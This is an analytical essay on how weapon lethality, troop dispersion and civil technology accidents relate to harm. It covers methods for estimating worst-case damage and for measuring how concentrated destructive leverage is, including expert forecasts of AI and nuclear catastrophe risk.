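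In the two wars in between, armies spread out too little for the weapons they faced. Civil War armies had rifles that could kill at several times the range of a musket, but they still fought in fairly dense lines. By 1918 armies had spread out much more, though still not enough. They had also spread too far for their reserves, who moved on foot and needed more than eight hours to cross the area. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization blamed this combination for the heavy losses and the stalemate on the Western Front. In the Second World War, trucks allowed armies to spread out further and still bring up reserves in about four hours.

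Four wars are a small sample, and the casualty figures support this account less well than the areas do. By the study's count, casualties in the average Civil War battle were about the same share of the men engaged as in a Napoleonic one. Longer-ranged rifles kept the armies apart, which made battles longer and less decisive, and that may be where the difference lies.

The study also estimated how many casualties each type of weapon actually caused. A 12-pounder cannon in the Napoleonic Wars caused about 24 a day and an American 105 mm howitzer in the Second World War about 20, although the howitzer's index is 162 times as high. Both estimates are rough. Dupuy had little evidence on how to divide Napoleonic casualties among weapons, and he included prisoners. His howitzer figure comes from the most intense fighting in Normandy. But even if the true howitzer figure were three times as high,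 the elasticity of casualties with respect to the index would be only about 0.2.

Theodore Ropp, a historian who contributed to the study, suggested that small units may learn to protect themselves from a new weapon faster than they learn to attack with it. Infantry learned to defend with the machine gun, and to survive it, well before they could use it effectively in an assault. Biddle (2023), in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine*, found that dispersion, cover and concealment were still greatly reducing the effect of new weapons. He concluded that the war was closer to evolution than revolution, but he wrote before small attack drones became as common as they are now, so his conclusion needs checking against later fighting.

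### Falling casualty rates and the elasticity of harm

Dupuy made a stronger claim in his later books. According to the Dupuy Institute's summary, he claimed that average daily casualty rates have fallen since 1600, with notable exceptions in the nineteenth century, while weapons became far more lethal. If that is right, the dispersion of troops more than offset the improvement in weapons.

The figures in the 1964 study support part of the claim. In sixteenth-century battles the winners typically lost 10 per cent of their men killed or wounded, and the losers 40 per cent. By the wars of the French Revolution the losses were 9 and 16 per cent, and under Napoleon they rose to 15 and 20 per cent. The study's figures for the world wars, 20.5 and 18 per cent a day, can't show whether this rise continued, because they cover heavily engaged American units on some of their worst days, while the older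 figures are averages over whole battles.

In the Dupuy Institute's *The Effects Of Dispersion On Combat* (2017), Lawrence checked the claim against a longer run of battles. He found that daily losses were roughly level from the 1600s to the 1800s, then fell systematically from the Napoleonic Wars to the Arab-Israeli wars, and seemed to settle at a much lower level. He noted that this partly contradicts Dupuy. The number of soldiers per kilometre of front also stayed fairly constant from 1600 until the American Civil War, and Lawrence tentatively concluded that factors other than firepower determined dispersion before 1815. So the decline in daily losses is real, but it began about two centuries later than Dupuy thought and coincided with the steepest rise in lethality.

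Since about 1815, a soldier's daily risk in battle has therefore fallen as weapons have become more lethal, even though weapons are built to kill. By this measure of harm, the elasticity with respect to weapon lethality has been negative.

Total military losses depend on how many soldiers fight and for how many days, as well as on each soldier's daily risk. An army of 100,000 that loses 15 per cent in a one-day battle loses 15,000 men. An army of a million that loses one per cent a day for a hundred days, and replaces its losses, loses a million. Battles that lasted a day in Napoleon's time lasted for months in the First World War, and industrial states could keep sending replacements. The daily rate also leaves out civilians, who made up most of the dead in the Second World War. Cities cannot spread out over the countryside as a division can. Total harm can therefore rise while daily casualty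 rates fall, so measuring it requires statistics on whole wars.

### Why nuclear weapons may break the pattern

Dupuy and his colleagues did not expect adaptation to limit the harm from nuclear weapons as it had with earlier weapons. A medieval papal edict had condemned the crossbow as inhuman, and early in the twentieth century people said that machine guns and high explosives had made war impossible. Armies coped with all of these weapons. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization accepted this history but denied that armies would necessarily cope with every future weapon. It described the atomic bomb as "a discontinuity of unprecedented magnitude". The bomb was also the only weapon on the study's list that might have altered the balance of power by itself, before anyone had worked out tactics for it.

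The dispersion figures help to explain why. Dupuy derived two rules from them. A force should occupy at least one square mile for every million points of its total index, and its reserves should be able to reach any part of that area within about four hours. If a Second World War corps had also carried a hundred 20-kiloton weapons, its index would have been about 6.1 billion, and the first rule would have required it to occupy at least 6,100 square miles. If the area kept the same shape, trucks at the wartime speed of 15 miles an hour would have taken more than seven hours to cross it, so the corps could have followed either rule but not both.

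Stefan Possony, who wrote the study's paper on tactical nuclear war, pointed out that troops who spread out too thinly can no longer use their ordinary weapons effectively. He expected them to dig in instead.

The study also found that armies usually needed about 20 years to absorb a new weapon into their tactics, and that they had always needed to learn from combat. They could do so because they lost battles and fought again, but no country can fight a series of nuclear wars to find out which tactics work.

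### Boilers, dams, chemical plants and airliners

Civil technologies provide a different test because they are not meant to cause harm. Their records also show why harm needs at least three measures: harm per unit of use, total harm, and the worst single event.

| | Harm per unit of use | Total harm | Worst accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers in the United States | Fell steeply in the 20th century | Fell from a few hundred deaths a year around 1900 | *Sultana*, 1865: more than 1,000 dead |
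| Large dams | Failures per dam fell after 1950 | Dominated by one disaster | Banqiao, 1975: 26,000 to more than 170,000 dead |
| Chemical plants | No reliable worldwide figure | No reliable count, but Bhopal stands far above other accidents | Bhopal, 1984: at least 3,800 dead, perhaps more than 15,000 |
| Passenger aviation | Fell about 39-fold in five decades | Fell, although passenger numbers rose enormously | Tenerife, 1977: 583 dead |

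Steam boilers come closest to a simple case of a technology becoming safer as it became more powerful. James Watt kept his engines at low pressure. After 1800, engineers such as Richard Trevithick switched to high-pressure steam, which got more work from a smaller engine but stored more energy in the boiler. The steamboat *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi while crowded with soldiers going home from Confederate prison camps. Around 1900, about one American boiler exploded each day. Explosions then became rare, even though the pressure in the largest boilers rose more than tenfold. The elasticity of harm with respect to power was therefore negative on every measure.

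Dams show that the three measures can diverge. The International Commission on Large Dams found that, outside China, 2.2 per cent of large dams built before 1950 had failed, compared with less than 0.5 per cent of those built later. The typical dam had become much safer. But in August 1975, a typhoon stalled over the Chinese province of Henan, and the Banqiao Dam and dozens of others collapsed. The lower estimate of the death toll covers mainly people who drowned, while the higher ones add deaths from hunger and disease. Even the lower estimate is more than ten times the toll of the Johnstown flood of 1889, the worst dam failure in American history. Anyone who had judged dams in 1974 by their falling failure rate would have badly underestimated the worst case.

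About 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate escaped from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, one December night and drifted over the sleeping city. The state government eventually confirmed 3,787 deaths from the gas, and more than half a million people reported injuries. Nobody knows how many people chemical plants kill worldwide per tonne of output, so we can't tell whether the industry was becoming safer at the time. In the United States today, chemical workers are less likely than the average worker to die in an accident at work, but that comparison leaves out people who live near the plants, who made up most of the dead at Bhopal.

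Aviation has the best records. The statistician Arnold Barnett and his colleague Jan Reig Torra estimated that a passenger's chance of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. At half a billion boardings a year, roughly the level of the late 1970s, the earlier risk implies about 1,400 deaths a year. At 4.5 billion, the level just before the pandemic, the later risk implies about 330. By these estimates, annual deaths fell by about three-quarters while boardings grew ninefold.

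The possible toll of a single accident rose as airliners grew. Two of the new jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife during the same decade in which the average flight was becoming safer. On 11 September 2001, nineteen hijackers used four airliners to kill nearly 3,000 people, more than any aviation accident has killed. Accident statistics did not reflect this risk, because they measure what happens when everyone on the flight deck wants to land safely.

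### How people made these technologies safer

Engineers and governments rarely knew in advance what would make a technology safe. After a series of American steamboat explosions, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia investigated the causes in the 1830s with government money, partly by bursting boilers on purpose. The explosions also led Congress to pass a weak safety law in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852, which required inspections and licensed engineers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866, had to pay when a boiler it had insured blew up, so it sent inspectors to look for cracks and faulty valves. After an explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, the state wrote detailed rules for boiler construction. By 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers had published a code that other states could adopt.

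Aviation made learning from accidents routine. After two Comet airliners broke up in the air in 1954, British investigators recovered wreckage from the sea and put another Comet's fuselage in a water tank. They raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked, which showed that repeated flights had weakened the cabin. Designers everywhere could use the result. Investigators now recover flight recorders after most serious crashes, and pilots can also report near misses.

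Disasters also led to new rules for the chemical industry. A release of dioxin at Seveso, Italy, in 1976 led to European legislation on major accident hazards, and Bhopal led to American laws on emergency planning and plant safety. The British engineer Trevor Kletz argued for the more basic remedy of keeping less of the dangerous chemical on site. This limits the worst damage a leak can do, even if every valve and alarm meant to prevent one fails.

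All these methods work best when accidents are frequent enough to study and small enough to survive. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a new rule has cut accidents by a fifth, and compares equal periods before and after the rule. If accidents occur independently, the drop stands out from chance (at two standard deviations) only when each period is long enough to expect about 180 accidents at the old rate. Each period would have to last about six months if there were one boiler explosion a day, and 9,000 years if there were one disaster every fifty years.

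Engineers can learn about some risks before a disaster by testing components, studying small failures that resemble the start of a large one, and calculating how several failures might combine. The nuclear power industry relies heavily on these methods because learning from repeated meltdowns would be unacceptable. The methods help only if people look for warnings and act on them. A phosgene leak killed a worker at the Bhopal plant in 1981, three years before the disaster. At Banqiao, the hydrologist Chen Xing had argued for more sluice gates than the builders installed. The Chinese authorities then kept details of the collapse secret for years, which stopped engineers elsewhere from learning from it.

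Calculations also leave out dangers that nobody has thought of. The Comet's designers had tested its cabin and believed it was strong enough. They learned otherwise after two crashes killed 56 people, and engineers could then fix the design. A country destroyed by a technology's first serious failure would have no comparable chance. People who expect AI to develop as a normal technology are in effect assuming that its failures, like the Comet's, will be small enough to recover and learn from.

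### Only survivors can read the record

The good record of past technologies is weaker evidence about extinction than it appears, because anyone who studies history must live in a world that has survived so far. Suppose two kinds of world are equally likely. In one, technology never threatens survival, and in the other, each century carries a 50 per cent chance of extinction. After a century, historians in any surviving world of either kind would find no record of extinction.

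Philosophers disagree about what such historians should conclude. By ordinary reasoning about evidence, survival raises the probability that they live in the safe world from a half to two-thirds, because survival is more likely there. Others reply that the probability should stay at a half, because a historian could not have observed anything but survival. On either view, surviving one century leaves at least a one-in-three chance that the world is the dangerous kind.

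This problem does not affect the fall in boiler explosions, since plenty of people would have survived to count them if the number had risen. A milder version affects the choice of examples. Boilers and airliners are familiar because people made them safe enough to keep using. Passenger travel in hydrogen airships ended soon after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, so these airships seldom appear on lists of technologies that became safer with experience. A fair test would start with every powerful technology people tried, including the ones they gave up.

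## How is the most damage a technology can do estimated?

A technology can do far more damage than its worst accident so far, as the collapse of the Banqiao Dam showed in 1975. Analysts estimate the maximum mainly by working out what physics allows, constructing a worst-case scenario, extrapolating from past events, or asking experts.

### Physical bounds

A physical bound starts from the energy or toxic material that a technology can release and the people within reach. Suppose that an accident releases a mass $M$ of poison, that a dose $m$ kills one person, and that the poison can spread over an area $A$ with $\rho$ inhabitants per unit of area. The number of deaths $D$ cannot exceed the number of fatal doses or the number of people in the area:

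$$D\le\min\left(\frac{M}{m},\ \rho A\right)$$

The leak at Bhopal released 40 tonnes of gas. If inhaling one gram were enough to kill (a round number chosen for the arithmetic), that was 40 million fatal doses. Fewer than a million people lived in the city, so its population sets a much lower limit on the possible deaths. The actual toll was in the thousands, because most of the gas blew away without anyone breathing it in.

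A tighter estimate must account for how the material escapes and spreads. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975), the consequences of a reactor meltdown depend mainly on how much radioactivity gets out, how the weather disperses it, and how many people it reaches. The estimate can exclude a nuclear explosion, because reactor fuel contains only 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, too little for one. The study also concluded that a large release was possible only if the fuel in the core melted, and the contents of the core limit how much can escape.

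Such calculations fail when the analyst overlooks a physical process. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected an explosion of about six megatons because they had treated lithium-7, which made up much of the fuel, as practically inert. The lithium-7 reacted, and the explosion reached 15 megatons. The fallout endangered anyone without shelter over about 7,000 square miles.

Harm can also spread by a route the analyst has not counted. A nuclear war could kill people far beyond the area destroyed by blast and fire if smoke from burning cities caused famine on other continents. The harm from something that copies itself, such as a virus or a computer worm, is limited only by the number of people or machines it can infect, not by the amount released at the start.

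### A worst case for a reactor

In the 1950s the US Congress was considering a law to compensate victims of a nuclear accident and wanted to know how bad an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory produced the estimate, which the Atomic Energy Commission published in 1957 as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, or WASH-740.

Brookhaven's analysts assumed a reactor with a heat output of 500 megawatts, which is small by today's standards. They placed it 30 miles upwind of a major city, according to Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter. In the worst case, the reactor suddenly lost its cooling water, the emergency cooling failed, and so did the containment building, which is meant to keep radioactivity in. The analysts calculated that this could kill up to 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property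 damage. It might also contaminate up to 150,000 square miles, an area almost as large as California.

The Atomic Energy Commission had no good way to calculate how likely such a reactor accident was, so it relied on a poll of experts, who put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year (Thomas Wellock, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, 2021). The Commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

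Brookhaven updated the study in 1964 and 1965. The new worst case was 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. The estimated death toll had risen 13-fold in eight years. Wellock explains that power reactors had become larger, so each held more radioactive material. A worst-case estimate applies to one design in one place, and engineers have to repeat it whenever the technology grows.

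The Commission hoped that a low probability would make the new figures less alarming. One contractor, with very little operating data, could say only that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of reactor operation. At that rate, a thousand reactors would have two major accidents a year. A second team combined failure data with expert judgement and put the chance at between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion. The two teams' figures differed by a factor of up to 20 trillion. The staff thought the estimates were useless, and the Commission did not publish the update until 1973, when a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups threatened to sue.

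Anyone who constructs a worst case has to decide where to stop. An analyst who has assumed that a reactor's cooling and containment both fail could add a wind blowing towards the city, then a blocked evacuation route, then a second reactor failing next door. Each addition makes the accident worse and less likely. Without probabilities, the stopping point is arbitrary, and critics can always call the scenario too mild or too far-fetched.

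### Adding probabilities

WASH-1400 was an attempt to solve this problem. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, led about 60 people on it for three years, at a cost of about $4 million. They began with event trees, which start from a fault such as a burst pipe and branch according to whether each safety system then works. They found the probability of each branch using fault trees, which work backwards from the failure of a system to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

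A fault tree can show why a backup can help less than expected. If a pump and its backup each fail to start once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if both pumps use the same power supply, and it fails once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of having no pump rises to about 11 in 10,000, and the power supply causes about 10 of those 11 failures.

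The team then calculated the harm for 140,000 combinations of possible release, weather and number of people nearby. The last column of the table shows each of the team's probabilities divided by the probability of a meltdown.

| Deaths soon after the accident | Chance per reactor per year | Share of all meltdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Any number, including none | 1 in 20,000 | All |
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 150 |
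| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 3,300, the largest toll calculated | About 1 in a billion | About 1 in 50,000 |

The largest death toll Rasmussen's team calculated is almost the same as the 3,400 Brookhaven calculated in 1957. But experts in 1957 put the chance of such an accident at about one in a million, and Rasmussen's team put it at about one in a billion. The two studies therefore agree on the damage ceiling, which doesn't measure likelihood, but differ by a factor of a thousand on the expected harm from the worst accident.

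The 3,300 deaths are only those that would occur within about a year. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance, the team expected fewer than ten early deaths but about 170 extra cancers a year among ten million people exposed. Over 30 years, that rate would produce about 5,000 extra cases, though the team expected it to decline. The extra cases would be hard to detect, since the same population would have 17,000 cancers a year anyway. Including these cancers changes the estimate of the most damage more than many of the engineering assumptions do.

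Critics of WASH-1400 found gaps in the data and errors in the calculations, and they objected to comparing well-measured risks, such as air crashes, with Rasmussen's very uncertain estimates of reactor risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected the study in 1979. The same year, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a series of minor faults and operator mistakes. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks, human error and shared causes of failure as major sources of risk, while most of the industry worried about the sudden rupture of a large pipe. Regulators soon began using the team's methods again.

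Experience since then can barely test the team's numbers. American power reactors have operated for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1975, with one meltdown. If the true rate were one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time would be about one in five, so a single meltdown is not very surprising. The one-in-a-billion figure is too small to test against any operating record.

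That figure is also the most vulnerable to omissions. The analysts conceded that they could not prove they had included every possible sequence of failures. If a cause they missed had only a one in 100 million chance each year of producing an equally bad accident, the worst case would be 11 times as likely as they calculated.

### Extrapolating from past events

If something has happened many times, the sizes of past events may indicate how large the next ones could be. This works well for people's heights, since nobody is twice as tall as the average adult. Wars, earthquakes and many other disasters have heavy tails, so rare, very large events account for much of the total harm. The simplest heavy tail is a power law. Above some minimum size $x_{\min}$, the chance that an event is larger than $x$ is

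$$P(X>x)=\left(\frac{x_{\min}}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The tail exponent, $\alpha$, sets how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. If $\alpha$ is 1.5, events ten times as large are about 32 times as rare. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. If the exponent is 1 or less, the average size of an event is infinite.

The worst event on record depends on how long people have been keeping records. For a power law with $\alpha$ above 1, the expected size of the worst of $n$ events is approximately

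$$E[W_n]\approx \Gamma\left(1-\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)x_{\min}\,n^{1/\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. With $\alpha=1.5$, the formula becomes $2.68\,x_{\min}\,n^{2/3}$. The table applies it to accidents that kill at least 1,000 people. The last column is for an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, with the same minimum and the same average of 3,000 deaths.

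| Number of accidents | Expected worst, power law | Median worst, power law | Expected worst, thin tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12,600 | 6,100 | 6,900 |
| 100 | 57,800 | 27,600 | 11,400 |
| 1,000 | 268,000 | 128,000 | 16,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,240,000 | 593,000 | 20,600 |

As long as the power law holds, each tenfold increase in the number of accidents makes the expected worst one 4.6 times as large. With a thin tail, the same increase adds only about 4,600 deaths to the expected worst one. The two distributions are hard to tell apart after ten accidents, because the worst accident is typically of a similar size in both.

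The median column shows why the record tends to mislead. In half of all histories with 100 accidents, no accident kills more than 27,600 people, which is less than half the expected maximum. An accident that breaks the record is on average three times as bad as the previous worst.

### Wars and the size of the world's population

Wars have an even heavier tail than this example. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), Cirillo and Taleb collected data on 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, and scaled the death tolls to the 2015 world population of about 7.2 billion. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, which may have killed 13 million of the 240 million people then alive worldwide, counts as about 390 million deaths after scaling.

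They estimated a tail exponent of between 0.6 and 0.7. Taken literally, this means that the average number of deaths per war is infinite, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than are alive. An ordinary average of past wars is too low, because it leaves out the wars, larger than any so far, that a tail this heavy implies could happen.

Cirillo and Taleb's solution is to stretch the scale so that the limit disappears, fit the tail, and then convert back. If $Y$ is the number of deaths and $N$ is the world population, the stretched value is approximately

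$$Z=-N\ln\left(1-\frac{Y}{N}\right)$$

This conversion barely changes the figure for any war that has happened. The middle estimate for the Second World War, 73 million deaths, becomes 73.4 million. A war that killed half of humanity would go from 3.6 billion to 5 billion, and one that killed 99 per cent would go from about 7 billion to 33 billion. The death of everyone would become infinite. Because $Z$ has no upper limit, statisticians can fit a power-law tail to it without contradiction, and when they convert the results back to deaths, the average is finite.

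Cirillo and Taleb call this average the shadow mean. For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths on the modern scale, it is 36.9 million, while the plain average of the recorded conflicts is 17.7 million. Averaging past wars would therefore underestimate the danger of war by about half. The estimated tail hardly changed when Cirillo and Taleb randomly removed up to a tenth of the large wars or used different historians' estimates of the deaths.

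However, the method takes the damage ceiling as an input. Cirillo and Taleb set it at the world's population, since a war cannot kill more people than exist. When they raised the ceiling by 25 per cent, to 9 billion, the shadow mean (the expected harm per war) rose by 9.5 per cent, to 40.4 million, an elasticity of about 0.4. With a lighter tail, such as one with an exponent of 1.5, the same change would have made almost no difference. So a technology that raises the damage ceiling can noticeably increase expected harm without making wars more frequent, if the tail is heavy enough.

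The same ceiling is questionable for most of the wars in the data. Cirillo and Taleb note that no war in ancient Italy could have affected people in Australia, whereas people now have the technology to kill everyone. Yet the largest conflict in their data, as a share of the world's population, is the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, fought mostly in the third century. These may have killed 19 per cent of humanity, compared with about 3 per cent in the Second World War. Historians are very unsure of the earlier figure, and combining decades of fighting into one conflict inflates it. But it suggests that a long war can cause a society enormous losses without advanced weapons if it brings famine and disease.

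The data also provide little evidence on whether the world has become more peaceful. Wars that killed at least five million people, by unscaled death counts, started on average 93 years apart, and the gaps varied so much that several decades without one do not show that such wars have become rarer. Cirillo and Taleb present their results as contradicting the claim that violence has declined, but elsewhere in the paper they say more carefully that present data are not evidence for or against a lasting change.

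The computer scientist Aaron Clauset reaches the more careful conclusion from a narrower set of wars, those between states since 1823, counting only deaths in battle. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), he finds that Lewis Fry Richardson was largely right to argue, in the mid-twentieth century, that wars begin at random and that their sizes follow a power law. He has also calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last at least another century before it could be clearly distinguished from chance. Nuclear deterrence, trade or democracy may still have made large wars rarer. Clauset's shorter record is better evidence on that question because modern states count their dead more reliably than ancient chroniclers did, but it contains far fewer wars.

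Extrapolation fails when there are too few events to fit a tail, or when the process that produces them changes. Both problems apply to nuclear war. No two nuclear powers have ever fought one, and a tail fitted to wars with other weapons may not hold for it.

### Asking experts

When there are no past events to count, researchers often ask people for their judgement. The largest such effort on threats to humanity was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It included 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", generalists who had been unusually accurate on short-term questions. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons, and revised their forecasts.

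The organisers could not wait until 2100 to see who was right, so they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast. This encourages forecasters to take other views seriously, but it measures how well they predict each other's opinions rather than the future.

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, taken from Rose Hadshar's account of the AI results and from *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

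| Threat | Forecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| All causes | Experts | 20% | 6% |
| All causes | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The figures for pathogens come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the funders were worried about spreading dangerous information.

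Superforecasters thought that a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Dividing their median forecast for extinction by their median forecast for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how bad they expected a catastrophe to be. On this measure, about one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes and one in 80 catastrophes from engineered pathogens. The estimate is rough because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. The ratios are still a better guide to the most damage a technology can do than the forecasts themselves, because they partly separate how bad a catastrophe would be from how likely it is.

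*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts.

Some of the short-term questions have since been settled, which gives a limited check on the forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and it reached that level that month. The experts' better forecast on this question doesn't show that they are also right about extinction,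 because the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and people's short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

A newer survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and then answer again. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts estimated how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk would do by 2030. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments took no further measures. The average estimate was 21.5 per cent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 21 per cent for people using AI in weapons and cyberattacks.

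These numbers look far higher than the tournament's, in which AI experts gave only a 0.35 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. Different definitions of catastrophe could explain most of the gap. The Delphi study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable harm to something intangible such as democracy. The tournament's definition required about 800 million deaths. A hurricane can do more than $100 billion of damage, so a respondent could expect a Delphi "catastrophe" without expecting anyone to die. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief rather than real-world frequencies. The percentages for the 18 risks also can't be added together, because one disaster might fall under several of them.

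Both exercises measure risk, which depends on much more than leverage. To estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, an expert has to guess how capable the systems will be, who will have them, what those people will want, and how well everyone else will prepare. When Saeri and colleagues asked the experts in the Delphi study to assume that organisations and governments would make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the estimated chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21 to 12 per cent. The experts could have reached the lower number without changing their view of what one person can do with an AI system.

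### When the damage depends on the user

Engineers can more easily calculate what might go wrong at a reactor because they know its core and location, and because nearly everyone who works there wants to avoid an accident. A general-purpose technology has none of these advantages, so the first three methods are all weaker when applied to it.

Physical bounds are much less useful for estimating the most damage a general-purpose technology can do. The electricity a data centre uses does not limit what its software can do to a hospital's records or a country's banks. We can still bound the damage by the people and property the technology can reach, but for anything used across most of the economy, this is close to everyone and everything. The same bound applies to electricity and AI, so it does not show which is more dangerous.

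Fault trees assume that parts fail by accident, at rates an engineer can measure. Someone who wants to cause a disaster can disable a pump and its backup on the same night, when the wind is blowing towards the city. The probability of that combination is then roughly the probability that such a person exists and gets in, which engineers can't estimate by testing pumps. The attacker can also change plans after reading the safety study.

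Extrapolation has a similar weakness, because past accidents are a poor guide to deliberate attacks such as the hijackings of September 2001. AI also changes from year to year, so each year's incidents come from different systems.

Experts can still give an opinion on almost any question, which makes elicitation the easiest method to apply to AI and the hardest to check. Researchers can make it more useful by asking about severity and likelihood separately, for instance by first asking how many people a given attack would kill if someone carried it out, and then how likely anyone is to try.

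Worst-case scenarios can also be adapted to estimate leverage. The analyst specifies a group of people, their skills, budget and time, and the defences they face, then works out how much damage they could do with the technology. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have examined human extinction through specific scenarios of this general kind. Because the inputs are fixed, the analyst can compare two technologies by estimating how much damage the same group could do with each. The estimate may be too low, however, because an attacker may think of a more damaging attack than the analyst did.

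## How can the concentration of leverage be measured?

Comparing technologies requires all five measures: damage per act, the smallest group that could cause it, cost and scarce inputs, number of holders, and time to damage compared with time to respond. Maximum damage alone doesn't show who could cause it, what it would cost them, or whether anyone could stop them in time. The five measures should be reported separately, because multiplying them into one score, as Dupuy did with the factors in his lethality index, could give the same result for a technology that lets a few governments kill millions of people and one that lets millions of individuals each kill a small number.

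### Damage per act

An act here means one decision and everything people do to carry it out. Records of past events show the typical damage from an act, and the methods in the last section estimate the maximum. An analyst should report both.

The measured concentration of leverage depends heavily on what counts as one act. A president who orders a nuclear attack makes one decision, but hundreds of crews may carry it out. Counting each warhead separately would make the damage per act look hundreds of times smaller. The decision is the better unit for measuring how much harm one group can set in motion.

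Indirect harm is harder to account for. In 1914 an assassin with a pistol killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand and his wife, which helped to start a war that killed millions. Counting the war's deaths would greatly overstate a pistol's damage per act. But leaving out all indirect harm would make an attack on a power grid look almost harmless, since most of the victims would die later, in hospitals or cold homes. Reporting direct and indirect harm separately is safest.

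In the United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use* (1969), fourteen experts called comparisons between classes of weapons "hazardous and often futile". They meant comparisons of military value, which depends on whether a weapon achieves its purpose as well as on casualties and the area destroyed. Deaths are easier to compare, but the warning still applies to any damage figure that leaves out the target and its defences.

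### Smallest sufficient group

One measure of concentration is the smallest number of people, with stated skills, who could carry out the act from start to finish. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos counts only people who can both obtain a weapon and deliver it on the necessary scale. He notes that the design of nuclear weapons is fairly well known, but he counts only two people who could end civilisation with them, the leaders of the United States and Russia.

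The best evidence comes from detailed histories of past projects, including failures, and from exercises in which teams attempt a harmless version of the task. Studying only successful projects is misleading because it leaves out groups of the same size that tried and failed.

Building a weapon and using it can also require very different numbers of people. More than 100,000 people worked on the first atomic bombs, and a crew of twelve dropped one on Hiroshima. If a finished weapon is easy to steal, the relevant number is how many people it takes to steal and use it.

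Smaller groups also keep secrets more easily. If each member has a 5 per cent chance of giving the plan away, a group of 50 has about an 8 per cent chance of keeping it secret, and a group of five has a 77 per cent chance. A tool that lets five people do the work of 50 would make a plot about ten times as likely to stay hidden, even if the weapon it produced were no more powerful.

### Cost and scarce inputs

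A cost estimate should cover materials, equipment, wages, testing and delivery. It should also list anything that money cannot quickly buy, because a scarce input can be a chokepoint even when it is a small part of the total cost. The most common mistake is to confuse the cost of making the first weapon with the cost of making one more.

A well-known set of figures shows how large that mistake can be. Writers on biological weapons often credit a 1969 UN panel with estimating the cost of causing civilian casualties over one square kilometre, usually at $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, $600 with nerve gas and $1 with biological weapons. But these figures are not in the UN report's chapter on costs, and the report concludes that chemical and biological weapons "are not a cheap substitute for other kinds of weapon".

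The report's own numbers allow a rough check of the $600 figure. The report estimates that a plant able to fill munitions with 10,000 tons of nerve gas a year would cost about $150 million, before running costs, and that 250 tons of another nerve gas could contaminate a city of 1,000 square kilometres. If both gases cost the same to produce, the plant alone would cost $3,750 per square kilometre after a year at full output. That cost would fall to $600 only after more than six years at the same rate, still excluding the bombers, which the experts said cost far more than the bombs they carry.

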